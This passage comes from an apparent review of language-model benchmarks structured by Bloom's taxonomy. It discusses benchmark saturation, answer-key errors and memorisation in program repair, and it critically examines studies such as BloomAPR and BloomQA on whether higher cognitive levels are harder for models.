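The real maximum can also be below 100 per cent, because answer keys contain mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics solutions written by language models, examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and found that the official answer to 16 of them was wrong or physically impossible. A model that solved all 99 correctly might therefore score only 84 per cent. Easy items probably have fewer such errors, but even a few matter when scores are near the ceiling. If 2 per cent of the answers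 in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 98 per cent, and a model that scores 99 per cent must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 widely used text benchmarks. For each one they took the difference between the best score and the fifth best, divided it by its standard error to get R, and calculated an index:

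saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five best models have the same score, and falls towards 0 as their scores move apart. A value of 0.7 or above counts as high in the study, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing models, reports from the same study that 14 of these were at 0.9 or above. It also reports that 55 per cent of the benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 43 per cent of those less than two years old.

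The count of 29 is probably too high. To keep benchmark size from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if a benchmark with n items had only √n. Take a benchmark with 10,000 items on which the best model scores 98 per cent and the fifth best 97 per cent. By the usual formula, the difference is about 4.5 standard errors, which leaves little doubt that the best model is better. With √n, the standard error is ten times as large and the index is 0.81, which classes the benchmark as highly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full n instead, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same category out of five. The index is therefore better at ranking benchmarks than at counting saturated ones. It also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so it can class a stagnated benchmark as saturated.

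### Possible causes at the lower levels

These figures cover whole benchmarks. Researchers have suggested several reasons why scores on lower-level items in particular might reach a ceiling, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

One reason scores reach a ceiling at Remember is that training text repeats well-known facts, such as the capital of France, so a model has many chances to learn them. Recall is not always easy, as Atlassian's acronyms showed. A ceiling at Remember may therefore mean only that the questions covered well-known facts.

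Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, could raise scores at any level, because a model can memorize the answer to an Analyze item too. But the lower levels are more exposed. Keeping a new Remember item private would not help if it tests a well-known fact, because the answer can already be in every model's training data. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were no more resistant to saturation than public ones, but this is weak evidence because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

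Answer options clearly raise scores at higher levels as well as lower ones. In IndustrialKnowEval, they brought two models close to full marks at the top level, Engineering Application. Multiple choice can therefore produce a ceiling at any level, and it affects the lower levels most only because authors use it there most often. Across the 60 benchmarks, the answer format made little difference to saturation, but the two groups of benchmarks also differed in age, which makes the comparison less reliable.

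Some benchmark designers also deliberately ask for easy lower-level items, as in IndustrialKnowEval and the pipeline of Islam and colleagues. A ceiling that results from such instructions is weak evidence about recall in general. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-curated benchmarks resisted saturation better, which fits this explanation because experts can write harder questions about the same material.

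Huber and Niklaus offer a more general explanation, which they present as a conjecture and did not test. Many models learn by predicting the next word or filling in a missing one, and Huber and Niklaus place both tasks at the lower levels. Later stages, such as training on human ratings, are harder to place, but in their view training as a whole never reaches the higher levels. They also equate the training task with the skills a model needs to do it well. Predicting the next line of a proof, for example, is much easier for a model that can follow the argument. Their results do not show a ceiling either, because scores on their one Remember task ran from 0.01 to 0.99. A better test would compare the same model's scores at each level before and after each stage of training.

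### BloomAPR: altering familiar bugs

The most detailed test of memorisation comes from software. Ma, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *BloomAPR*, studied automated program repair, in which a system receives a faulty program and rewrites the code. (This is not the Ma who built EduEval.) They started from Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs in Java projects. Each bug comes with the developer's fix and with tests that the faulty program fails. They chose 217 bugs that each lie within a single function, and built tasks at four levels from them:

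- At Remember, the system gets the original bug. In one case, a function that turns text into a number mishandles scientific notation such as "1e0".
- At Understand, the bug stays the same but the functions and variables have new names. One version uses long meaningless strings, and another uses alternatives suggested by GPT-4o, such as "parseIdx" for "_parseIndex". The program behaves exactly as before.
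- At Apply, the system gets a short new program, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a bug that shows up in a similar way.
- At Analyze, a bug with the same underlying cause appears in a different real project. For the scientific notation bug, the new code checks a number character by character and looks nothing like the original. Ma and colleagues found suitable code for 104 of the 217 bugs, in 28 projects.

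The study leaves out Bloom's Evaluate and Create levels. Its 2026 revision covers three older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and StarCoder2) and three newer ones (GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3-Coder). Each model was used in two repair systems, ChatRepair and CigaR, for a total of 12 combinations. Both systems run the tests and let the model try again.

Ma and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 190 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection from Python projects. This time they tested only the three newer models, inside a system called SWE-agent. The table shows the share of bugs for which a system produced a patch that passed all the tests:

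| Level | Task | Defects4J, 12 combinations | SWE-bench Lite, 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Original bug | 54–83% | 32–61% |
| Understand | Meaningless names | 22–58% | 24–49% |
| Understand | Reworded names | 28–56% | 24–55% |
| Apply | Similar bug in a short new program | 72–94% | 88–96% |
| Analyze | Same cause in another real project | 3–23% | 58–72% |

On Defects4J, renaming lowered the repair rate for all 12 combinations with both kinds of names, and all 24 drops were statistically significant. There is also direct evidence of memorization. StarCoder2's training data is public and includes the Defects4J projects. Without internet access, the other models could often explain a bug and complete its fix from a small piece of the code, and the three newer ones rebuilt an entire function. With GPT-3.5, both repair systems kept submitting the same fix for one bug after the renaming,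 despite the error messages. The fix could not work because it contained the old function names, and memorization is by far the most likely explanation for why they kept submitting it.

Scores stayed below the ceiling despite this familiarity. The best combination repaired 83 per cent of the original bugs, and no combination reproduced the developer's exact fix for more than 23 per cent of them.

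Memorization may not explain the whole drop in repair rates after renaming. Names such as "parseIndex" show what the code is for, and a human programmer would also do worse without them. Researchers could separate the two effects by renaming identifiers in code with bugs that developers discovered after the models' training ended. The models could not have memorized those bugs, so if repair rates fell just as much, the lost information would be the cause.

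In a smaller experiment, Ma and colleagues left the names alone and only added or removed comments, which don't affect how a program runs. They picked three bugs that all 12 combinations had repaired. After the changes, 70 of 144 attempts failed. Some of these failures are probably regression to the mean, because the bugs were chosen for having been repaired every time, and none of the 144 attempts used the unaltered versions. But while one bug was still repaired in 40 of 48 attempts, another was repaired in only 5 of 48, which is too large a drop to blame on luck.

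The scores closest to a ceiling are at Apply, partly because the tests are weak. Ma and colleagues inspected the results for 50 of these bugs and judged that the 12 combinations had truly repaired between 34 and 56 per cent of them, so stricter marking would have shown the task to be difficult. In one case the only test input was "$HOME". The patch handled it correctly but would have split a longer command such as "echo $HOME/bin" incorrectly.

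The fall to low scores from Apply to Analyze on Defects4J is also not a pure measure of analysis, because ChatRepair and CigaR were given only extracts of the code. SWE-agent had access to the whole project, and repair rates with it were between 58 and 72 per cent at Analyze. The two studies differ in other ways too, so access to the project may not be the only reason for the higher rates.

The level labels in this study also need careful reading. *DepthCharge* cites an earlier version as finding scores of 81 per cent at Remember and only 43 per cent at Apply, where the bugs had minor variations. In the revised version, minor variations belong to Understand, and Apply has the highest repair rates.

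### Asking easy questions more than once

A model that scores 97 per cent may fail the same few items every time, or it may be able to answer every item but make occasional random errors. Both cases give the same average, but repeated trials can tell them apart. If an item counts only when the model answers it correctly four times in a row, a model that always fails the same 3 per cent of items still scores 97 per cent. One that errs at random on 3 per cent of its attempts scores 0.97⁴, or about 89 per cent.

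Google's benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) applied this idea to questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. Under the strict rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly in repeated runs.

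The best five of 18 models got between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions right on a single try. Under the strict rule they averaged 86 per cent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4, a spread of twelve points instead of two. If the 136 families count as independent items, the best and worst of these five are nearly three standard errors apart, though models with neighbouring scores may still be equally good. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, as Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

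The strict rule separated weaker models even more. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All 12 passed at least 98.5 per cent of the families when one success in several tries was enough, but their scores ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent when they had to be right every time.

Strict scoring makes differences between models look larger, but much of the extra precision comes from collecting more answers. For example, two models that make only random slips might score 96 and 98 per cent on 200 items. If an item counts only when a model answers it correctly four times in a row, their scores fall to 85 and 92 per cent, and the difference grows from about one standard error to 2.3. Averaging the four tries on each item would give almost the same precision. If each model fails the same items on every try, four tries provide no more information than one. Strict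 scoring is still the better choice for estimating how often a model will get through a routine task without a mistake.

Humanity's First Exam does not sort its questions by Bloom's levels, and many of them, such as counting the mugs, involve carrying out a procedure, which is closer to Apply than to Remember. Kelly and colleagues also kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts, to exclude questions that were already saturated. The models would therefore probably be more reliable on ordinary easy questions.

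Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31 per cent were mistakes about position, direction or path, and 23 per cent were miscounts. Scores can be far from a ceiling even on tasks that sound elementary. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder test of visual perception from the same month, accuracy on counting ranged from only 4.6 to 27.5 per cent.

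Consistency also matters in tests without pictures, such as repairing software bugs. Ma and colleagues made five versions of each of the 217 short programs at the Apply level. The 12 combinations repaired all five versions for 39 to 81 per cent of the bugs, compared with 72 to 94 per cent in the main test, which had one version of each.

### Saturation on hard tests

If saturation came from the simplicity of recall, difficult reasoning tests should have avoided it, and for a while many did. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 much harder questions, and gave as the reason that models had passed 90 per cent on MMLU.

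By September 2026 saturation had reached research mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and its hardest part, Tier 4, is at research level. On 12 September, the Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the best result on FrontierMath at 94 per cent by September, compared with the 32 per cent Todd had expected by the end of the year.

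Every Tier 4 problem has been solved by at least one model, but this doesn't show that any single model solves them all reliably. Repeated trials might still reveal differences between the best models on Tier 4, as they did on the easy questions about mugs and neon signs.

Epoch AI has instead moved to unsolved problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) describes a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in a form that a computer can check. The problems have no published solutions for a model to memorize. But nobody knows how many can be solved within the budget, so the benchmark's ceiling is unknown.

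Research mathematics requires more than Remember and Understand. Saturation therefore depends on how difficult the items are for models at the time, and an item's Bloom level is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Lower-level items may have saturated earlier because test writers made them easier.

### What can be done about it

Questions about rarer facts still test the Remember level, but models score lower on them. *DepthCharge* reaches rarer facts through follow-up questions. It begins with common knowledge, picks a concept the model mentioned in a correct answer, finds a fact about it in a published source and asks about that fact. The questions move from encyclopedia facts through textbook and professional knowledge to specialist research, with 30 questions at each step. Five models answered questions on medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing. Their expected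 depth, meaning the number of steps for which they could keep answering correctly, ranged from 3.45 to 7.55 depending on the model and subject. No model was best in every subject.

The models probably failed partly because the questions covered rarer knowledge, but the number of steps they lasted does not prove this. A model that got 85 per cent of the questions right at every step would also fail eventually. Because the follow-ups depend on a model's own answers, the models also face different questions, which makes comparisons less precise. Using these follow-ups also changes what the test is for. A hospital may care more about whether a model gets common drug doses right every time than about whether it knows an obscure mutation.

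Altering the items is the best remedy if memorisation is the problem, but it is expensive. The *BloomAPR* experiments took more than six months and cost over $42,800. An altered item can also be harder or easier than the original for reasons unrelated to memory, as happened with the meaningless names and the short programs. Researchers therefore need to alter unfamiliar items in the same way for comparison, or at least check with human solvers that the difficulty has not changed.

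Repeated trials need no new items, so they are the easiest remedy for most benchmarks. Running each item four times takes four times as much compute, but easy items are usually short. Repeated trials cannot correct a wrong answer key, and they add little if the models consistently answer nearly every item correctly.

The last option is to drop the lower levels, as Islam and colleagues did. This makes sense for a benchmark meant only to rank the strongest models. For other purposes, a saturated level can still be useful. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid, saturation means that models can do the task. A small set of easy items can also serve as a check on new versions of a model. If the old version made 2 mistakes in 200 items and the new one makes 20, something has gone wrong, even if the new version is better at research mathematics.

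## Whether higher levels are harder for models

Researchers who report scores by Bloom level often expect scores to fall from Remember to Create. This expectation goes back to the 1956 handbook, in which each level includes the ones below it and adds something. For example, judging an argument requires understanding it first, so there are more ways to fail. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), a study of how models answer university course questions, treats the levels as a scale of "cognitive difficulty".

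The idea of a hierarchy combines three claims:

- Average difficulty: items at higher levels get lower scores.
- Prerequisites: success at one level requires success at the levels below it on the same material.
- Separate abilities: each level measures something that the others do not, so someone can be strong at one and weak at another.

Two tasks can measure the same ability even if one is harder and the other is a prerequisite for it. For example, fewer people can lift 80 kilograms than 50, and everyone who can lift 80 can also lift 50, but both lifts measure strength. Two abilities can also be separate without either being a prerequisite for the other, as with swimming and juggling.

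The claim that lower levels are prerequisites for higher ones is the easiest to refute. If a model that can answer an Analyze item can always answer the matching Remember item, its Analyze score cannot be higher than its Remember score, apart from lucky guesses. But lower scores at the higher level do not prove that the lower level is a prerequisite, because the higher-level items may just be harder.

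### Tests of the hierarchy on people

*Using of structural equation modeling techniques in cognitive levels validation* (Ćurković, 2012) reviews half a century of attempts to find the hierarchy in exam results. In one of the first, from 1966, Kropp and Stoker gave students aged 15 to 17 a set of intelligence tests and four tests with a subtest for each of the six original levels. The expected order held only for the first four levels, from knowledge to analysis. The higher the level, the more closely its scores correlated with general intelligence.

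Madaus, Woods and Nuttall (1973), in *A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom’s Taxonomy*, used the same data to test whether each level leads to the next. If each level depends directly only on the one below it, knowledge affects application only through comprehension. For example, if neighbouring levels have a correlation of 0.8, knowledge and application should have a correlation of about 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Once a student's comprehension score is known, the knowledge score should not help predict application. Madaus and colleagues estimated the links between neighbouring levels and the links that skip a level, then added general ability to the model. Both kinds of link depended very heavily on general ability, which means that students who did well at one level did well at the next largely because they were able students.

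The structure they found looked more like a Y than a ladder. Knowledge, comprehension and application formed the stem, which split into one branch for analysis and another for synthesis and evaluation. A 1979 study by Miller, Snowman and O'Hara confirmed this shape, which implies that analysis is not a step toward evaluation.

Gallini (1983), in *A General Approach for Testing for Correlated Errors in Longitudinal Data*, found more support for the original order of the top three levels. The data came from a test of analysis, synthesis and evaluation taken by 337 pupils in a programme for gifted children. A model with the levels in that order fitted the scores, but only after Gallini allowed some of its error terms to correlate. The link from synthesis to evaluation was fairly strong, but the one from analysis to synthesis was weak. All the pupils had scored in about the top 5 per cent on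 a standard achievement test, and such a narrow range of ability can make real links look weak. A good fit does not establish the order, because a model with the order reversed often fits equally well.

Ćurković's own data are mainly evidence about whether the levels are separate abilities. In June 2010, 9,626 Croatian students took a final school mathematics exam. The exam's writers had assigned each of the 45 items to knowledge, comprehension or application. In the statistical model, the correlations between the three levels were 0.95 or higher, so a student's standing on one level almost completely predicted their standing on the others.

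This result has two weaknesses. Only five items tested application, and three of them had little in common with the rest of the test, so the measure of application depended mostly on two items. The test's designers also chose types of item that had separated strong from weak students well in earlier years. Ćurković suspects that this made all the items behave alike, which would make separate abilities hard to detect.

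A different method has produced nearly the opposite result. Pattisapu Fox and Golden (2020), in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Modeling to Investigate Learning Taxonomy Assumptions*, studied two university exams in social psychology, taken by 86 and 47 students. They used keywords to sort the questions into three groups within Understand: explaining, classifying or comparing, and inferring or interpreting. They compared two statistical models. In one, each question required only its own group's skill. In the other, every question also required a common skill, such as remembering the material. The model without the common skill was more probable for both exams.

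Pattisapu Fox and Golden conclude that this contradicts a basic assumption of the taxonomy. But if nearly all the students remembered the material, remembering would make no difference to who answered each question correctly, so the statistics could not detect its role. The classes were also small.

A test of the hierarchy can fail because its items are labelled with the wrong levels. Ćurković describes a 1997 study in which Gierl asked thirty seventh-graders to think aloud while they solved mathematics items. Their thinking matched the level the item writers had intended only about 54 per cent of the time. If nearly half the items at a level call for some other kind of thinking, even a strict hierarchy of abilities would be hard to detect in the scores.

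The 2001 revision makes a weaker claim than the handbook because it allows the levels to overlap. Krathwohl still expected the midpoints of the six levels to run from simple to complex, but this is about the typical item at each level, so a handful of items could not refute it.

Complexity is also not the same as difficulty. *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination*, a 2023 study, compares the two on 1,956 questions from a question bank for neurologists:

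| | Lower-order questions (893) | Higher-order questions (1,063) |
|---|---|---|
| Human users | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| Weaker model | 71.6% | 62.7% |
| Stronger model | 88.5% | 82.0% |

People found the two groups equally hard, while both models did worse on the higher-order questions. The stronger model's drop of 6.5 points is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. People may differ from the models because they forget obscure medical facts, which makes recall as hard for them as reasoning about a patient, while models retain more of what they have read. Consistent with this, the stronger model beat people by 15 points on the lower-order questions and by 8 on the higher-order ones. This is some of the best evidence that higher levels can be harder for models in particular, although both models are long out of date.

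### BloomQA

The neurology questions at the two levels covered different material, but in BloomQA, a January 2026 benchmark, a model answers questions at four levels about the same situation. Chen, Khiem and colleagues describe the benchmark in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*.

A language model extracted single practices from three published sources of advice: the US government's dietary guidelines, a book on university teaching, and a guide to recovering from a stroke. One practice was to limit alcohol to two drinks a day for men and one for women. Experts checked the practices, and after further filtering 55 remained for diet, 36 for teaching and 52 for caregiving.

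GPT-4o-mini then wrote about 5,000 short scenarios in each field. In each one, somebody violates one practice, but the violation is not stated. A filter rejected giveaway phrases such as "failed to". Three experts checked 50 scenarios from each field and judged 96 per cent acceptable overall.

In one scenario, a lecturer asks 155 students to predict the outcome of current political events. Keeping track of all the predictions proves impossible, and some students have forgotten theirs by the time the lecturer returns to them. The table gives the question at each level and the correct option in shortened form:

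| Level | Question | Correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Which practice does the scenario violate? | Get the full learning benefit from predictions |
| Understand | Which practice explains why the problem arose? | Without this benefit, students may lose interest and miss insights |
| Apply | Which practice should the lecturer use next time? | Address the students' predictions in class discussions |
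| Analyze | Which practice fits best compared with the others? | Predictions engage students, but may not work if students are unprepared or the timing is poor |

The wrong options describe other practices picked at random from the same field. Diet questions have four options, and the others have five. Chen and colleagues left out Evaluate and Create because they doubted that multiple choice could test them validly.

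For the test they used 600 scenarios from each field, which gave 2,400 questions per field. Eight models took it: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Mixtral 8×7B, Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) and Qwen 3 (80 billion). All date from 2023 to 2025. The instructions told them to reply with only a letter, so they could not write out any reasoning first. Averaging the eight models' scores gives these results:

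| Field | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 62% | 56% | 49% | 74% |
| Diet | 67% | 56% | 62% | 58% |
| Caregiving | 67% | 73% | 72% | 81% |

The scores don't fall steadily from left to right in any row. In teaching, they drop from Remember to Apply, as the hierarchy predicts, and then jump by 26 points at Analyze. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70 per cent at Remember and 90 per cent at Analyze. In caregiving, all eight models did better at Analyze than at Remember. In diet, seven of the eight did worse, and Kimi-K2 scored about the same on both.

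Each model's score at each level is based on 600 questions, so differences of this size are far too large to be chance. Chen and colleagues fitted a regression that allowed for some practices being harder than others. The odds of a right answer at Remember were about half the odds at Analyze in teaching, two-fifths in caregiving and one and a half times in diet.

To measure discrimination, they subtracted the worst model's estimated accuracy on each practice from the best model's. The median difference was 0.71 in teaching, 0.51 in diet and 0.43 in caregiving. They reported that 35 of the 36 teaching practices, 33 of the 55 dietary ones and 30 of the 52 caregiving ones separated the models strongly. They give the threshold for "strongly" as 0.5 in one place and 0.2 in another, so its meaning here is unclear. They cannot have used 0.5 for the caregiving count, because more than half of those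 practices pass and their median difference is only 0.43.

The difference between the best and worst models also depends heavily on one very weak model. In teaching, Mixtral scored between 20 and 21 per cent at every level, which is the score expected from guessing, although it averaged 68 per cent in caregiving. A fault in the prompt or in the processing of its answers seems more likely than complete ignorance of teaching. Llama 3.3 averaged 36 per cent in teaching, while the other six models all averaged between 67 and 73 per cent, so much of the apparent discrimination between models in teaching comes from Mixtral and Llama 3.3.

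Six practices had an estimated accuracy below chance. Five of them were dietary, including advice for pregnant or breastfeeding women, for which GPT-4o-mini had often written scenarios about men. Dropping all six practices changed each model's score by at most about six points and didn't change the rankings.

### What BloomQA's levels measure

Chen and colleagues interpret the results as showing a difference between models and people, in that models sometimes reason well at Analyze but fail at Remember. This would be a striking finding if the questions tested the levels they are labeled with.

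The Remember question tests classification, and the model does not have to recall the practice because it is one of the options. A recall question would be "What is the most alcohol that the US dietary guidelines allow a man per day?", with no options given. BloomQA has no such questions, so a low Remember score does not show that a model has forgotten the guidelines.

The Analyze options also contain more clues to the answer. In the example about predictions, the correct option has six words at Remember and more than thirty at Analyze. The extra text includes a caveat that the practice may not work if the timing is poor, and poor timing is what went wrong in the scenario. A model can choose the correct option by matching the caveat to the scenario, without comparing the merits of the five practices. Even the short version contains a clue, since the scenario mentions predictions and only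 one of the five options does.

The low Apply score in teaching may have a different cause. In the example question at that level, the correct answer is to address the predictions in class discussions, which the lecturer was already struggling to do with 155 students. One of the wrong options suggests digital discussion boards. These might help, so a model could choose that option for that reason and get no credit.

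Longer options cannot explain everything, because the Analyze options in diet also list advantages and drawbacks, yet models scored lower at Analyze than at Remember in that area. The instructions for writing diet scenarios called for a mix of good and less good choices, so one scenario may involve several practices. Rewriting the options may also have removed quantities and other details that distinguished the practices.

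A simple experiment could pair each of the four questions with each of the four sets of options, making 16 combinations per scenario. If scores varied with the options but hardly changed with the question, the gaps would be due to the wording of the options rather than the supposed level.

Chen and colleagues also looked for signs that some levels are prerequisites for others. They report that after success at one level, the success rate at the others was between 0.87 and 1.00, while after failure it was between 0.00 and 0.34. These rates may describe whole practices. They cannot describe single answers about teaching, because models got 62 per cent of the Remember questions and 49 per cent of the Apply questions on teaching right. At most 49/62, or about 0.79, of the successes at Remember could therefore go with a success at Apply, which is below the reported minimum of 0.87.

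Whatever the unit, the levels are likely to be strongly linked, because all four questions about a scenario have the same practice as their answer. A model that recognises the practice in one question will probably recognise it in the others, which explains the link even if no level is a prerequisite for another.

### Other departures from the expected order

As with BloomQA, scores did not simply fall as the level rose when Zhang and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on the MoocRadar collection in 2023. The middle levels were the hardest, both for the models and for the students who had taken the online courses. They suggest that Apply questions, such as calculations and deductions from chemical theorems, leave many chances for a mistake, and that a model's command of language helps it with analysis and evaluation.

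That may be right, but the questions differed in more than level. Some combinations of level and knowledge type contained only a single question. The mix of formats was also uneven, and GPT-4 got 75 per cent of true-or-false questions right, compared with 64 per cent of those with one correct option. If the Evaluate questions included more true-or-false items, guessing alone could have raised their average score.

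Zhang and colleagues also compared each model's strengths with the students' across all 20 combinations of five levels and four knowledge types. The correlation rose from 0.26 for the oldest model to 0.47 for GPT-4, which they took as a sign that newer models resemble people more. With only 20 data points, some based on one question, the rise could easily be due to chance.

Herrmann-Werner, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing ChatGPT’s Mastery of Bloom’s Taxonomy Using Psychosomatic Medicine Exam Questions*, examined the reasoning errors behind GPT-4's wrong answers. In March 2023 they gave the model 307 multiple-choice questions from a German medical school. It got 93 per cent right with a detailed prompt and 91 per cent with a short one. Two researchers read the explanations for the 52 wrong answers and assigned each reasoning error to a Bloom level. Of the 68 errors, 29 belonged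 to Remember, 23 to Understand, 15 to Apply and one to Evaluate.

These error counts don't show that lower levels are harder for GPT-4. The levels describe its mistakes, not the questions, and nobody counted how often it got each kind of reasoning right. If the explanations contained 1,000 recalled facts and only two judgements, 29 wrong facts would be an error rate of about 3 per cent, and one wrong judgement would be a rate of 50 per cent.

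Assigning a mistake to a level can also be difficult. In one question, a man has had physical complaints without a medical cause for ten months. GPT-4 diagnosed somatization disorder, which requires symptoms for at least two years, and its explanation did not mention the requirement. Herrmann-Werner and colleagues counted this as a failure to remember. But GPT-4 may just as well have stored the rule and not used it, which would be a failure to apply. Asking GPT-4 directly how long the symptoms must last would have helped distinguish the two.

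In the same study, how hard students found a question predicted GPT-4's failures better than the question's level did. The median success rate among students was 90 per cent on the questions GPT-4 got right with the detailed prompt and 71 per cent on those it got wrong. (The abstract can give the opposite impression, because it uses "higher difficulty" for a higher share of correct answers.) In the neurology study, too, the models' scores fell as the questions became harder for people.

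A third medical study found no clear effect of level. In *Evaluating the strengths and weaknesses of large language models*, Shojaee-Mend, Mohebbati and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5, Claude 2 and Google's Bard on 20 neurophysiology questions, in English and Persian. Three physiologists marked the answers from 0 to 5. Scores on the twelve lower-order questions and the eight higher-order ones did not differ significantly (p = 0.613).

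With so few questions, this is not evidence that the levels are equally hard. The marks had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so even if all 120 answers were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would be about plus or minus 0.6 points. The true interval is wider, because each question produced six answers and those were not independent. The test could easily have missed a gap of half a point or more.

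### Recalling rare facts

The Remember level isn't necessarily the easiest. The simplest reason is that a test writer can always choose a rarer fact, such as Atlassian's acronyms or the specialist details in *DepthCharge*.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the MoocRadar test with two related passages from the course subtitles added to each question. GPT-4's score rose from 68 to 77 per cent in the humanities, but only from 61 to 63 per cent in science and mathematics. Many of its mistakes in the humanities were therefore probably due to gaps in its knowledge that a relevant passage could fill. Passages helped less with calculations, where knowing the material is only part of the task.

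A model with a search engine can look up a rare fact, so its Remember score may reflect the search more than the model's memory. To compare recall with other kinds of thinking, researchers have to switch search off or give every model the same documents.

### What "higher" can still mean

A defender of the taxonomy can reply that a level describes the kind of thinking an item demands, not how difficult it is, so a hard Remember item and an easy Evaluate item pose no problem. Several benchmark designers have moved toward this view. IndustrialKnowEval declines to rank its levels by difficulty, and EduEval, by Ma and colleagues, objects to a rigid hierarchy.

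The reply is sound, but accepting it means dropping the claim about average difficulty. If level and difficulty are separate, a fall in scores from Remember to Evaluate doesn't show that a model is bad at judging, since the Evaluate items may simply be harder, and a rise doesn't show that it is good at judging.

Something of the hierarchy survives for items that contain one another. Take BloomQA's rule about alcohol and two questions without answer options:

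- Remember: What is the most that the guidelines allow a man to drink in one day?
- Apply: A man had 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 2 drinks on the seven days of a week. On how many days did he exceed the guidelines?

The answers are two drinks and one day. To answer the Apply question, a model has to recall the limit and then compare seven numbers with it. If it recalls the limit 70 per cent of the time and then makes the comparison correctly 95 per cent of the time, it will get the Apply question right about 67 per cent of the time (0.70 × 0.95). Apart from lucky guesses, its score on the Apply question can never be higher than its score on the Remember question.

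Now suppose the Apply question states the limit. The model no longer needs to recall anything and answers correctly 95 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent at Remember. Apply is now easier for the model than Remember, even though the arithmetic is the same.

A lower level is therefore a prerequisite only when the higher-level item does not supply the necessary knowledge. Many test writers deliberately supply it so that a gap in knowledge does not hide good reasoning. BloomQA does this at every level by listing the practices among the options, so its results cannot show whether a model must remember the guidelines before it can analyse a violation of them.

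"Higher" can then mean that an item requires the same operation as a lower item, plus another. This is close to Bloom and colleagues' description of a complex behaviour as a combination of simpler ones. We can use this definition to make predictions about matched items like the two above, but not about how a set of Remember items on tax law compares with a set of Evaluate items on poetry.

Medical questions also provide evidence of falling scores, but without such matching. The models Zhou and colleagues tested generally did worse as the tasks moved from exam questions to real patients, but the answer format and scoring rule also changed.

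### Using the labels to predict success

If level made a consistent difference, knowing an item's level should help predict whether a model will get it right. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, May 2026) addresses a slightly different question. The study had 12 models, including GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, work through 38 tasks, among them mathematics, programming, translation and moral judgement. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, the effort the task had taken, its own ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10.

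Bhattacharyya and colleagues then measured how well each rating separated right answers from wrong ones. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a more favourable rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for an uninformative rating and 1 for a perfect one. On a subset of the tasks, ratings of ability reached 0.89 for both GPT and Claude. For most models, effort or ability worked better than confidence, which researchers usually ask for.

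Three other models labelled each task by Bloom level and by four other schemes, one of which separates tasks that call for quick intuition from those that call for slow deliberation. Each task was given the majority label under each scheme. The three models agreed moderately, with an average kappa of 0.57.

The best rating for predicting failure depended on the type of task. Effort was most often the best predictor for tasks that require complex reasoning, while confidence and ability did better for retrieving facts. This makes sense, because extra effort does not usually help a model recall a fact it has failed to retrieve. Whichever rating was used, failures were easier to predict in factual and evaluation tasks than in tasks that required several steps of reasoning or combining material.

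Evaluation thus belongs with retrieval here, although Evaluate is the fifth of the six levels and Remember the first, so predictability does not decline steadily as the level rises. All five schemes showed significant differences, so the effect is not specific to Bloom's taxonomy, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the main divide is between retrieval and reasoning. Tasks from the standard and hard halves of the set did not differ significantly under any scheme, which fits the view that a task's type of thinking is separate from its difficulty.

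The comparison between levels is still rough. Only one of the 38 tasks was labeled Remember, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues dropped that level when they compared the ratings. The other 37 tasks are split among the remaining levels, so one or two unusual tasks could shift the result for a level.

The study also does not test whether the labels predict success itself. A direct test would predict whether each answer is correct from the subject, the format and people's success rate on the same item, then check whether adding the Bloom level makes the predictions more accurate on new items. BloomQA's regression comes closest to this, and the level made a significant difference there. But Analyze items were easier than Remember items among the teaching questions and harder among the diet questions, so a prediction learned from the first set would have been wrong for the second.

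## What higher-level scores show about differences between models

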